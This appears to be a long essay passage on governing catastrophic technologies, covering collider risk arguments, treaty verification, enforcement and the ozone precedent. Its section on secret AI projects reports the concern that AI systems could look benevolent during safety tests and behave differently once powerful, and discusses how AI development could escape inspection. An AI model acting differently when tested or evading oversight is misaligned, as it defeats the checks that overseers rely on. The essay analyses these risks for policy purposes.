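A safety report can call a disaster impossible and still be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from this. The three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute pointed out that a report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. To find the overall probability, one must add the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed:

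P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the catastrophe, and A means that the argument is sound. The number in the report is P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound.

They illustrated the formula with invented numbers. Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. The report looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. The reader thinks disaster is very unlikely even if the report is flawed, and puts that chance at one in a thousand too.

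- If the argument is sound, the contribution is 0.999 × one in a billion, or just under one in a billion.
- If the argument is flawed, the contribution is one in a thousand × one in a thousand, or one in a million.

The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

A lower probability in the report would make almost no difference to the total. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Johnson recalls that the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10<sup>-40</sup>, which is a decimal point followed by 39 zeros and a one. If that figure replaces one in a billion in the formula and the other two numbers stay the same, the total is still about one in a million.

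There is some evidence for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physics may be more reliable, but the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an older accelerator on Long Island, ran for five years before two researchers noticed a gap in the case for its safety.

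That case relied partly on the fact that high-energy particles from space had been striking planets and stars for billions of years without destroying them. But if such collisions did destroy planets, only people on a lucky planet would be left to consider the question. When the researchers corrected for this, they still found a very low risk, below one in a trillion a year. The accelerator was already running, though, before anyone could have known that the conclusion would hold.

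The authors also applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose the world would accept an average of 1,000 deaths from running it. With 6.5 billion people at stake, the chance that the safety argument is flawed and disaster follows must then be below about one in 6.5 million. If only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent. They did not think anyone had justified a number that low, and they wanted people from outside theoretical physics to help assess it. Wilson cited their article as the source for an actual risk of between one in 10,000 and one in a million, but they had stressed that their numbers were only illustrations.

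The weak point is the probability of disaster if the argument fails. The authors admitted that people have very little idea what it is. A physicist could object that most experiments do no harm even when the theory behind them is wrong, and choose a number small enough to make the problem disappear. The authors would fairly reply that this number needs an argument too, but a judge would still have no number to use.

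They had a better answer to the complaint that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. There is no plausible way for a pencil to do that, so not dropping it is just as likely to be fatal, and the two fears cancel out. Their reasoning again depends on whether someone can describe how the disaster would happen.

The formula would make the rebuttal stage of Wilson's mechanism more demanding. A developer could not satisfy the experts just by reporting a tiny probability of disaster. A second, independent argument would help much more. If two independent arguments each have one chance in a thousand of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. CERN's 2008 analysis of black holes took a somewhat similar approach. The physicists argued that any black holes would evaporate, and that if they didn't, they would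 be unable to shed their electric charge. If both arguments failed, the survival of certain dense stars still ruled out the kinds of black holes that could quickly consume the Earth.

The formula may matter less for AI, because few people claim that the risk is one in a billion. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes the probabilities proposed for an AI disaster as "very far from tiny". The paper accepts that these figures are rough and contested, but treats that as normal in risk management, where somebody has to decide anyway and doing nothing is one of the options. If an AI company did report a negligible risk, the formula would apply in full.

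### Would a different court have done better?

Wilson thought the ordinary courts were badly equipped for such cases, partly because of how American judges treat expert evidence. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a federal judge decides whether an expert's evidence is reliable enough to hear. The factors include whether the theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it and whether they generally accept it.

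Johnson applied these criteria to the collider and found that they did not work. No one could confirm that the machine could destroy the Earth unless it did so. CERN's main paper on black holes had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but physicists had also examined the critics' papers online at length. General acceptance strongly favoured CERN, but the physicists whose acceptance counted belonged to the community running the experiment, and they would have stopped the project themselves if they had shared the critics' fears.

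Wilson made *Daubert* sound a little stricter than it is. General acceptance is only one consideration under *Daubert*, in which the Supreme Court replaced an older rule that made it essential. Wagner and Sancho's case ended before any expert could testify at a trial, and *Daubert* was not the reason they lost.

Wilson proposed that the treaty require every state to set up a "science court", which would have to consider minority scientific opinions whether or not they could be tested. Alternatively, states could create an international court open to individual citizens, like the European Court of Human Rights. The judges would ideally be lawyers who understood the science. For some activities, the developer would have to prove that there was no unacceptable risk. According to Lin-Easton, Arthur Kantrowitz and the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had already advocated something similar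 to a science court for airing technical disputes in public.

A science court in Hawaii would have failed for the same reason as the ordinary court there, because the United States did not control the collider. CERN's immunity would have blocked one in Switzerland unless the treaty removed it. An international court with authority over CERN could have overcome both problems, so it is the better of Wilson's two options, though it is also harder to get states to accept. Its judges would still have had to decide how much weight to give a theory that nearly all physicists rejected, even with an instruction to take it into account.

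Some training in science would not have been enough to settle the question either. John Ellis, a CERN physicist, seemed to think that the main paper on black holes might be too hard even for well-educated physicists from other fields. Johnson also doubted that judges could avoid the physics by comparing costs with benefits. The American judge Richard Posner had tried this for the Long Island accelerator. He valued human extinction at $600 trillion, discounted that figure, multiplied it by a small probability, and found that the project would lose $100 million. Johnson replaced two of Posner's guesses, the value of the research and the value of a life, with others that seemed equally reasonable, and got a gain of $1.1 billion.

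Johnson's own suggestion was that judges should leave the physics alone and estimate how likely the scientists were to be wrong. Although he did not put it in terms of the formula, this amounts to looking for evidence about P(not A). He wanted judges to consider four things:

- whether the underlying theory is new or changing quickly;
- whether the scientists may have made mistakes in their models or calculations;
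- whether groupthink or wishful thinking has affected their judgment;
- whether they have careers or money at stake.

Courts know how to investigate such matters. The board that examined the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* blamed NASA's culture as much as the piece of foam that broke the shuttle's heat shield.

The history of safety arguments for the Large Hadron Collider was not reassuring. In 1999 physicists said that accelerators in the foreseeable future would be too weak to make black holes. Two years later, new theories implied that the collider might make them after all. The safety argument in 2003 was that any black holes would evaporate, but a leading expert on evaporation questioned that theory in 2004, and CERN later stopped relying on it. The argument from dense stars came in 2008. Johnson thought this history justified a serious hearing, but he remained agnostic about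 whether a judge should stop the collider.

American law already gave judges some basis for acting on a small risk. In 1946 a federal appeals court heard a case about a Kentucky coal company whose mining might have sent a landslide onto a passing train. The judges accepted that this was unlikely but still sided with the railway, because "a court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". The collider risk differed because its mechanism was in dispute, whereas everyone knew that mines can cause landslides, and the lower court had found some slipping of the ground probable.

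Johnson's questions would make nearly every large project look suspicious, because most ambitious research uses new theories and employs people whose careers depend on it. He recognised that general distrust of science could halt any experiment, but he did not say how much suspicion would justify an injunction. His approach might still work quite well for an AI company. A judge who could not follow the code could find out who had approved the safety report, what they stood to lose if the project stopped, and whether anyone outside the company had checked their work.

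## How would anyone have checked that states complied?

A government that gives up dangerous research will want to know that its rivals have given it up too. Inspectors would have to confirm that known laboratories were following the rules, and somebody would also have to look for undeclared ones. The 2006 framework convention could delay this checking because it began with governments' own reports and set almost no limits, but the more demanding proposals would have needed it from the start.

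| Proposal | Checks on known sites | Ways of finding hidden work |
|---|---|---|
| Howard's Version A (peaceful use) | Visits by other governments after advance notice; requests to watch experiments | A duty to report dangers |
| Howard's Version B (ban) | Monitoring by a new organisation; challenge inspections of former facilities | A global monitoring system; states' own intelligence; challenge inspections of unmonitored sites |
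| Hughes | Closer monitoring than for nuclear power; tracking of materials and vetting of staff | Satellites, disease surveillance, and a watch on computer networks and scientific papers |
| Wilson | Registration, notice of regulated work, open records, inspections and a cap on the number of laboratories | Tracking of DNA synthesisers and other equipment |

### Visits and registers

Howard took the inspection rule in Version A from the Outer Space Treaty, which opens every station and vehicle on the Moon to the other parties. Nobody had set foot on the Moon when states agreed to this in 1967, so they gave up very little. Howard's Article XI would have opened all nanotechnology facilities and equipment on Earth, including those of private companies. A government that wanted to see foreign laboratories would have had to admit foreigners to its own.

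Visitors had to give reasonable advance notice so that the host could take safety precautions and avoid disrupting its work. Notice does little to weaken inspections on the Moon, where nobody could hide a base in a week, but a laboratory could remove a sample and wipe a computer in an afternoon. Article IX also let a government ask to watch another country's experiments, but the host only had to consider the request, and the two sides had to agree on the conditions. Neither article deals with a government that denies having a laboratory.

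Version B, the ban, would have made one part of the inspectors' job easier, because a nanotechnology laboratory would itself be a violation. Under Version A, inspectors would have to work out whether the laboratory was making weapons. Howard allowed challenge inspections of former nanotechnology research sites and of sites nobody was monitoring. A government could complain to the new organisation about "unnecessary, unwarranted or malicious" requests, but Howard did not say whether a complaint would delay the visit and so give the host time to remove evidence.

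The organisation would have checked compliance mainly through its global monitoring system, supplemented by "national technical means", the diplomatic term for a state's own satellites and other intelligence equipment. Howard left the details to an annex he never wrote, and it is hard to imagine what the system would have looked for. One of the field's basic tools was the scanning tunnelling microscope, which scientists could use both to see atoms and to move them. In 1990 two IBM researchers used one to spell the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms. A satellite could not have spotted such a microscope in a university basement, and an inspector who found one would still have had to establish whether people used it only to see atoms.

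Howard knew he had left the hardest problems open. He asked how anyone could verify the intention behind a piece of research, and how companies could admit inspectors without giving away their secrets.

Wilson's system was closer to ordinary regulation. His experts would set a threshold of danger, and any laboratory above it would have to register internationally, give notice of regulated work and let international inspectors see its records. He modeled this on a 2002 American food safety law, which requires companies that supply food to the United States to register with the Food and Drug Administration, announce certain shipments and open their records to its agents.

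One weakness in the plan is that an unregistered laboratory is harder to detect than an unregistered food company. The food company has to sell its products in America, so someone is likely to notice it. A laboratory with a dangerous virus may never sell anything, and Wilson included no challenge inspections for suspected sites, so his register would mostly have listed laboratories willing to be on it. The plan could still have helped to prevent accidents, because careful inspectors can find a faulty air filter in a registered laboratory. The cap would have helped too, by limiting each state to the number of these laboratories that its regulators could effectively oversee.

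Wilson's best idea for catching people who did not register came from the Harvard biologist George Church. Church proposed that governments license DNA synthesisers, which make genetic material to order, fit them with electronic locators and have them programmed not to make dangerous sequences. Hughes had already described the scheme in 2007, adding that only approved laboratories could buy the machines. In Wilson's version, the experts would review the list of forbidden sequences once or twice a year.

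Tracking DNA synthesisers is the most practical check in any of the proposals, because many virus-makers would need one and the check doesn't depend on their honesty. But it would have come late. Wilson reported that people could already buy synthesisers on eBay, and that an untrained buyer could have strands long enough for certain viruses within six weeks. A list of known dangers might also miss a newly designed virus.

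Hughes mentioned a similar safeguard for nanotechnology. Manufacturers would build small factories with sealed, encrypted software that blocked the production of dangerous devices, and only vetted engineers would have access to the code. He and Wilson also suggested failsafes for AI, but neither named any equipment that inspectors could trace as they could a DNA synthesiser. AI ran on computers that anyone could buy for other purposes.

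### The inspections that governments had just refused

Howard and Hughes both wrote after an attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention had failed. In 1986, partly to make up for the lack of inspections, the convention's members had begun exchanging information each year on their biodefence programmes and highest-security laboratories. A group of government experts then studied whether verification was feasible. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, the members accepted the experts' conclusion that useful measures existed, and in 1995 they began negotiating a binding protocol.

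By 2001 the chairman of the talks had a draft under which countries would declare relevant facilities, and inspectors would visit randomly selected ones to check that the declarations were accurate. If one country accused another of making or using biological weapons, a challenge investigation could follow. According to NTI, an American security organisation, the draft that the United States rejected in July of that year included both the visits and the investigations.

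Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, announced the decision in Geneva on 25 July. The official text, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), gives two main reasons: the draft would "not improve our ability to verify compliance", and it would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Mahley also thought it would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States would not support the draft "even with changes".

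It is difficult to satisfy both main objections at once, because inspectors with more access would catch more cheats but also learn more secrets. The United States argued that this draft would let cheats escape while still exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

Other governments thought the United States had helped create the weakness it complained about. According to *Verification woes*, an article in the Indian magazine Frontline, negotiators had considerably diluted the protocol to protect American biodefence work and trade secrets. Cuba's delegate made the same complaint. Iran said that if the United States objected to the very idea of a protocol, it could have said so years earlier and spared everyone the effort. The Acronym Institute, which published Howard's journal, also reported that Iran accused the Americans of inconsistency because they had insisted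 the protocol was about disarmament and not trade, yet criticised Iran for wanting to delete references to commercial secrets.

The talks might have stalled even without the American decision. Developing countries wanted the protocol to help them acquire biotechnology for peaceful purposes. Iran also objected to the weight the United States gave the Australia Group, an informal arrangement through which some countries coordinate export controls. Better inspection methods would not have settled these disputes over who could buy equipment.

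The work did not restart, although CBS News quoted Japan's delegate, Seiichiro Noboru, as saying that it would have to start again from the beginning. At a review conference late in 2001, the United States proposed formally ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the Arms Control Association reported that no other country wanted this. When the conference resumed the next year, the members left the mandate in place but agreed only to hold annual meetings.

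Hughes mistakenly claimed that the United States had left the convention itself, and used this as evidence that countries will not give up defensive research. Two weeks before the announcement, Mahley had told a committee of the House of Representatives that the United States "is not thinking about withdrawing its support" from the convention, according to the State Department's International Information Programs office. The events of 2001 support a narrower conclusion, because the United States accepted a ban on germ weapons but refused to admit the inspectors who would have checked compliance. A government might treat a ban on dangerous nanotechnology or AI the same way.

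States had accepted inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, despite the size of the chemical industry and its trade secrets, so the failure did not prove that inspection was impossible. Hughes cited a 2004 study in which Amy Smithson (he gave her name as Stimson) argued that inspectors could monitor biotechnology plants without learning commercial or military secrets, but he did not think such inspections would be enough.

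### Surveillance in place of inspection

Hughes expected inspection to fail even where governments allowed it, because people can deceive monitors and laboratories were getting smaller. He thought dangerous biological or nanotechnological research could take place in buildings an order of magnitude harder to detect than a nuclear weapons plant. His example was the germ laboratories that the Bush administration had accused Iraq of hiding in trailers. They turned out not to exist, but he thought somebody could have built them. Neither the United States nor Russia had been willing to accept "anytime, anywhere" inspections even of nuclear sites.

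Hughes wanted monitoring more intrusive than the International Atomic Energy Agency's, backed by automated global surveillance. Laboratories would have to account for their materials, keep records, and train and vet their workers. Intelligence agencies would read scientific papers to identify worrying lines of research and the people pursuing them. The World Health Organization already had a network for detecting new epidemics, which Hughes treated as a model for the rest of the monitoring.

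For nanotechnology, he borrowed a proposal the researcher Robert Freitas had made in 2000 to use satellites to look for the heat from self-copying machines that had escaped into the wild. By one estimate, they could consume all the living matter on Earth in about a week, but Freitas's analysis suggested that they would probably starve, burn up or spread slowly enough for people to respond. If that is right, an early warning could save many lives.

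However, satellites and epidemic networks would detect an escape only after somebody had broken the rules. They could not detect a laboratory designing the machine or the virus, and the first signs of an escape would not necessarily show which country was responsible. They would be valuable in an emergency, but a government deciding whether to trust its rivals would learn little from a lack of detections.

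Hughes's system also relied on people. In a democracy, trade unions, campaigners and ordinary citizens can ask what a laboratory is doing or report a strange pattern of disease. He considered this a condition for effective control because he thought the main threats were secret military programmes and groups hidden inside closed states. But citizens are least able to speak in those places, so this source of information would be weakest where Hughes most needed it. He admitted that so much surveillance raised "grave questions" about freedom but proposed no specific limits on who could use the information.

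### Why a "facility" seemed irrelevant to AI

Hughes thought AI would be the hardest of the three technologies to inspect. He wrote that the idea of a facility was "completely irrelevant" for AI research, and that surveillance would have to extend throughout the world's information networks.

This conclusion was reasonable given what he believed about computers in 2007. He wrote that computing power had been doubling every 18 months and expected ordinary desktop machines to match the complexity of the human brain within a decade. If a mind emerges from sufficiently complex processing, as he thought it might, a researcher could then create one at home. He also suggested that the computers connected through the internet had already reached that level together. A "self-willed" intelligence might therefore appear without anyone having built it, leaving inspectors with no building to inspect and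 perhaps no developer to question.

The argument holds only if dangerous AI needs nothing more than common hardware. Hughes did not foresee that developers would train the most capable systems on many thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that are hard to hide. But many people who worried about AI at the time also imagined the danger coming from a small team with a clever program.

Hughes proposed instead that the companies and public bodies already fighting computer viruses work with police and cyberwarfare agencies to watch for self-willed programs. Such a network might well notice a program copying itself between computers, but it would not detect one on a machine disconnected from the internet. Virus hunters also rely heavily on having seen similar code before, and nobody had a sample of a self-willed program. Hughes did not say what signs they should look for.

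### Checking that a person gave the order

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, examined how inspectors could verify a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Military robots were a smaller problem than general AI, and Gubrud and Altmann got much further with the details, but the forbidden feature was a matter of software in both cases.

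They thought a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be fairly easy to check, because an inspector can see whether there is room for a person inside. A treaty that allowed remote control but banned autonomous attack would be much harder to check, because installing new software or flipping a software switch could make a compliant drone break the treaty. Proving that the code contains no option for autonomous attack is "virtually impossible", and the search would be far too intrusive for any military to accept.

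They proposed to check each attack afterwards instead:

1. The control console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands given. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record.
2. A sealed device beside the console calculates a "hash" of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit. It stores the hash with the time of the command. The authors called the device a "glass box", because its design would be public.
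3. A second glass box on the weapon records when it fires and receives the hash and time from the console.
4. Inspectors collect the codes periodically and check that the boxes are working. The treaty organisation stores the codes, which would be gibberish to anyone who stole them.

If a drone destroys a truck and another government suspects that no human chose the target, the treaty organisation asks for the record of the attack and recalculates its hash. If the state has edited the video, the new hash won't match the stored one. If the command came two seconds after the shot, the command cannot have caused it. The organisation can check both without seeing the drone's software or the records of any other attack.

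The system could not detect a secret weapon with no glass box, or an autonomous mode that a military had prepared for a future war and never used. Gubrud and Altmann wanted commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment. A soldier might still approve every target the computer suggested without thinking about it, and a video of the soldier's hands could not show whether that had happened.

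Gubrud and Altmann had a partial answer to the problem of secret weapons. They argued that a military would have to develop and test an important autonomous system on a large scale, which would be difficult to hide. In a shorter statement, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they argued that national intelligence should reveal any programme big enough to be a serious strategic threat. They also pointed out that states regularly respect some bans that have no compliance measures, such as those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. But a country gains little by violating a ban on bullets, and they accepted that weapons of strategic importance might need stronger checks.

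Their method would be hard to transfer to general AI. A shot happens at a particular time and place, and investigators can usually examine it later. A company building a dangerous AI might do nothing so distinct until the machine was out of control, and if the risk was existential, it would then be too late for an investigation to help.

### Looking for a secret AI project

In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, took up the harder case of human-level AI and compared its control with the history of nuclear weapons. Some writers had called for regulation to slow AI down. Others had replied that competition between countries would defeat such regulation, as it had often defeated efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined where the comparison between the two technologies fails.

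Shulman developed the point about verification with Stuart Armstrong two years later. A nuclear weapons programme needs rare radioactive materials and large, specialised equipment, which inspectors can count. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) thought AI research needed only skilled people and computers, so verifying a treaty would require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers throughout every member country.

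Such monitoring might find a large government project, because hundreds of researchers and their machines are hard to hide from anyone watching both. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, cites the 2009 paper for the related point that private developers will find it harder to stay hidden as government surveillance improves. A small team using ordinary computers would be much harder to find, as would a project run by the government that was supposed to be helping the inspectors.

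Inspectors would also have less time to catch a secret AI project than a secret bomb programme. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb four years after the United States, and Britain, France and China followed over the next fifteen years. Shulman and Armstrong thought that an AI able to speed up research enormously could put its owner many generations of technology ahead within months. Inspectors who discovered a bomb programme a year late could still do some good, but a country that hid this kind of AI project for a year might already be too strong for anyone to stop.

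Finding the project would not show whether it was safe, either. The two authors warned that many AI systems could appear benevolent during safety tests, while they were weak, and cause great harm once they had more power. An inspector might have full access to the laboratory, run every agreed test and still approve a dangerous machine. None of the treaty proposals included a solution to this. Wilson's independent risk assessments would have faced the same problem with AI, which, unlike a virus, might behave better because it was being tested.

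Shulman and Armstrong still thought that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, which might make them willing to accept more intrusion. They also suggested that early AI systems could make control feasible. If those systems caused no catastrophe and gave some countries a decisive advantage, those countries could use them to enforce safety rules and slow the later stages of AI development. But by then the leading countries would have won the race that a treaty was meant to prevent, and other countries would have to trust the winners' AI systems to check compliance.

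## What would have made states comply?

Detecting a treaty violation achieves little unless the government responsible faces consequences, and a treaty doesn't bind governments that never joined it. The early proposals often treated these two problems as one. The United States never joined the Convention on Biological Diversity, so no penalty in that treaty could have applied to it. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. A heavy penalty might have deterred the Soviet Union from cheating, but it might also have discouraged it from signing.

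### Why a government would rather regulate less

The prisoner's dilemma that Abbott described makes both problems hard. Suppose that countries A and B can each regulate a risky technology strictly or loosely. In this example, with invented numbers, each country that chooses loose rules gains 3 points from faster growth and prestige. It also raises the chance of an accident that crosses borders, and this added risk takes 2 points from both countries.

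| | B is strict | B is loose |
|---|---|---|
| A is strict | A 0, B 0 | A −2, B 1 |
| A is loose | A 1, B −2 | A −1, B −1 |

If B is strict, A gets 1 point with loose rules and 0 with strict ones. If B is loose, A loses 1 point with loose rules and 2 with strict ones. A therefore does better with loose rules whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both choose loose rules and lose 1 point each, although they would have preferred the 0 they would each have got if both had been strict.

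A treaty that fined countries with loose rules 2 points would solve this, but only among its members. A does best by staying out while everyone else obeys. If B joins and A doesn't, A keeps its 1 point and B is left with −2.

One remedy is to keep the treaty from taking effect until enough countries have ratified it. If neither A nor B is bound until both have joined, a country that stays out remains at −1. The Montreal Protocol on ozone could take effect only after at least eleven ratifications, from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Wilson's outline has no such condition.

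The dilemma also depends on what governments believe. If A thought its own loose rules would lose it 4 points instead of 2, it would regulate strictly for its own sake. A government convinced that a self-copying machine would kill its citizens hardly needs a treaty to stop building one. Loose rules become tempting again when the danger looks small or experts dispute it, as they did for both molecular nanotechnology and general AI.

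With more countries, a single outsider can do a lot of damage. Wilson wanted every state in his treaty because dangerous work could otherwise go on in the unregulated ones. Suppose twenty countries have laboratories that handle engineered viruses. Without regulation, each country has a 1 percent chance a year of releasing a pandemic, and with regulation a 0.01 percent chance (also invented numbers). The chance of at least one release in a year is then:

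- about 18 percent if no country regulates;
- about 1.2 percent if nineteen do;
- about 0.2 percent if all twenty do.

The one outsider leaves the world with six times the risk it would face under a complete treaty, which may be far too much if the harm is extinction. The treaty still helps, because it cuts the risk to a fifteenth of what it was. But it would achieve very little if researchers in the other nineteen countries took their most dangerous projects to the outsider, as Richard Seed threatened to do with human cloning.

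### Fines and damages

Wilson proposed the most detailed penalties. A laboratory that failed to meet the safety rules would pay a substantial fine. A government that failed to regulate its laboratories properly would pay for any significant damage that resulted. If states set up the international court he suggested, it could take over enforcement from the experts and issue penalties and injunctions.

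Making governments pay for damage comes too late, because after an extinction nobody would be left to sue or to pay. He had found the same flaw in the Cartagena Protocol's liability rules. The objection also applies to Howard's two drafts, which both make a state liable for damage that its nanotechnology causes in another member country.

People who expect to pay for an accident take more care to prevent it, but this incentive is weaker when the damage would exceed what they can afford. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs an experiment with a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. On average the experiment does $1 billion of harm, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so on average it pays only $100,000. A large government could pay much more, though probably not $10 trillion.

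Wilson's proposal included a better tool, which was to let his experts punish violators "whether or not their activities cause any harm". They could punish a laboratory for a broken air filter before it caused a plague. Fines and injunctions can also be imposed before any harm is done, so they suit a hazard that has never occurred. A government can enforce them against a company by seizing its money or sending the police, but they are much less effective when the laboratory belongs to the government. Wilson did not say what would happen if a state ignored the court.

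### The Security Council and military force

The usual last resort is the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force. Under Howard's proposed ban on nanotechnology, a state could be referred to the Council after the new organisation had considered whether its failure to enforce the ban was deliberate. His peaceful-use treaty had no such step. A state that secretly built a nanotechnological weapon would have broken that treaty even if it never used the weapon, but the draft names no penalty.

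Referral would not have helped much against the most powerful countries, because any of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a decision to act. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States then vetoed a draft Council resolution calling for compliance with the judgment. When Howard wrote, the United States was also spending more on nanotechnology than any other country, so his final sanction would have been weakest against the country doing the most research.

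Hughes wanted enforcement to be more automatic. He thought treaties on these technologies should contain triggers for measures ranging "from economic sanctions to military force". One of his models was the protection of patents and copyrights, where a country that lets its firms copy foreign inventions can face international sanctions. Most governments have a reason to tolerate that system because they want access to one another's markets.

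Hughes's examples of tougher enforcement were mostly failures. The UN could not pressure Iraq, Iran or North Korea into cooperating with arms inspectors, and it could not mobilise force against Sudan, which was obstructing an investigation into genocide in Darfur. The UN had more than 100,000 peacekeeping personnel in the field, but he described the forces as ad hoc and underfunded. UN members had shown little interest in a permanent force that could enforce world law.

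Hughes saw these failures as a reason to build stronger institutions. But the Security Council did not always succeed even when it acted. It imposed sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, and North Korea carried out five more by 2017. A government that expects to be punished can also withdraw from a treaty. North Korea had already announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

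Attacking a nuclear-armed country to enforce the treaty could cause the kind of catastrophe that the treaty was meant to prevent. A state could also attack because of a mistaken belief. The Bush administration justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq partly by pointing to Iraq's failure to cooperate with inspectors, but the mobile germ laboratories the administration had described did not exist. Hughes called the invasion disastrous. Such mistakes would become more likely if laboratories shrank as he expected.

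### Persuasion and practical help

Abbott preferred to avoid coercion altogether. His approach suits governments that are willing to regulate but lack the means. He worried about "risk havens", countries with scientists good enough to produce or use a risky technology but without the regulators to control it. Money, model laws and foreign advice might help such a country get trained inspectors, which a fine would not do. He also hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies, researchers and professions compete to be seen as responsible. International officials could encourage this by endorsing voluntary codes that met agreed standards.

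Abbott's evidence that governments will follow rules they aren't bound by came from banking. The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and bank regulators, issues guidelines on how much capital banks should hold, and many countries put them into practice. The 2008 financial crisis showed that the guidelines were inadequate. Abbott admitted that their popularity may have helped the crisis spread, but he also took that popularity as proof of how powerful voluntary cooperation can be. He was probably right, but if every country adopts the same mistaken safety rule, the mistake may harm all of them at once.

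Voluntary cooperation is also less dependable when a government has a reason to act alone. Guidelines encouraged regulators in the European Union and the United States to consult each other before adopting important rules, but according to Abbott, the EU adopted REACH, its programme for regulating chemicals, without the expected notice and consultation. If close allies behave this way over chemicals, rivals are unlikely to cooperate better over a technology with military uses.

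In a prisoner's dilemma, each country already knows that both would be better off if both had strict rules, so more information won't change its choice. Pressure from other governments might, if it harmed the country more than lax rules helped it. Countries also deal with one another year after year, so each can threaten to relax its own rules if the other cheats. Such threats often keep both sides compliant, but they do little if cheating gives one country a lasting lead or if the first accident kills everyone.

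### What the ozone treaty did about outsiders

Wilson cited the Montreal Protocol only for its voting rule. He could have borrowed more from it, because the protocol gave countries strong reasons to join.

One reason was that Article 4 restricted trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force in 1989. Later they also stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members and banned imports of non-members' products that contained them, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-member could avoid these bans by showing that it already kept to the protocol's limits. Each new member left the outsiders with fewer countries to trade with, so staying outside became more expensive.

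The other reason was help for poorer countries. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals had ten extra years to meet the limits. In 1990 the members also agreed to create a fund to pay the additional costs of switching to substitutes. It began with a three-year budget of $160 million, which would rise to $240 million if more large developing countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

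The parties also combined pressure with help when a member broke the rules. In 1995 Russia said it would not be able to stop making the chemicals on time. The other parties restricted its exports of the chemicals, and foreign donors helped pay to close the factories.

In the two-country example, a trade ban that takes 2 points from an outsider turns A's gain of 1 into a loss of 1, so A does better to join. This works when the gain is commercial, but if loose rules also gave A a military advantage worth another 10 points, A would still do better to stay out. A government developing a secret weapon also may not plan to sell it abroad. The ozone treaty required a smaller sacrifice than it might seem, because substitutes for the chemicals were being developed and people could keep using refrigerators, whereas a country that gives up a decisive weapon may have nothing to replace it with.

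A ban on selling equipment to outsiders has a better chance of working for emerging technologies, because it can slow even a government that doesn't care about exports. Members of Wilson's treaty could have agreed to sell DNA synthesisers only to one another. That would have worked best if a few countries made all the machines, and less well once people could buy them second-hand on eBay. For AI, refusing to sell ordinary computers to non-members would have been hopeless. Trade limits became realistic only once the most capable systems depended on specialised chips from a few suppliers.

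Aid like that provided by the ozone fund could also encourage states to comply, but mainly with safety measures. Rich countries could pay for better containment in poorer countries' laboratories for a tiny fraction of what a pandemic would cost. Paying a major power to give up a military lead would cost far more, and it might refuse at any price. Some kinds of aid could also increase the risk. The ozone fund could safely share the technology for making substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals, but sharing advanced biotechnology might teach more people how to build a weapon.

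### Would a global authority be dangerous too?

All these remedies are based on the assumption that more international control would make people safer. Lerner (2018) disputes this in *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, arguing that supporters of global governance overstate the benefits of collaboration and understate its drawbacks.

He begins with feasibility, arguing that countries that expect military or commercial gains from AI or nanotechnology will not want to hand over control of these technologies. He adds that scientists can easily evade voluntary codes, and that the rewards in money and reputation for doing so may be enormous. Much of this is hard to dispute, and it is consistent with the weaknesses in the penalties and in Abbott's persuasion.

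Lerner next argues that separate efforts are better at solving hard problems. People in one institution tend to converge on the same ideas and have little to gain by disagreeing with their superiors. He calculates that if ten independent teams each have a 10 percent chance of finding a solution, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent. He thinks the chance would be considerably lower if everyone worked together.

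This is a good argument for letting several countries look for a vaccine, because one success is enough. The same reasoning counts against letting many laboratories run dangerous experiments. If ten independent laboratories each have a 10 percent chance of releasing a plague, the chance that at least one does is also 65 percent, and one release may harm everybody.

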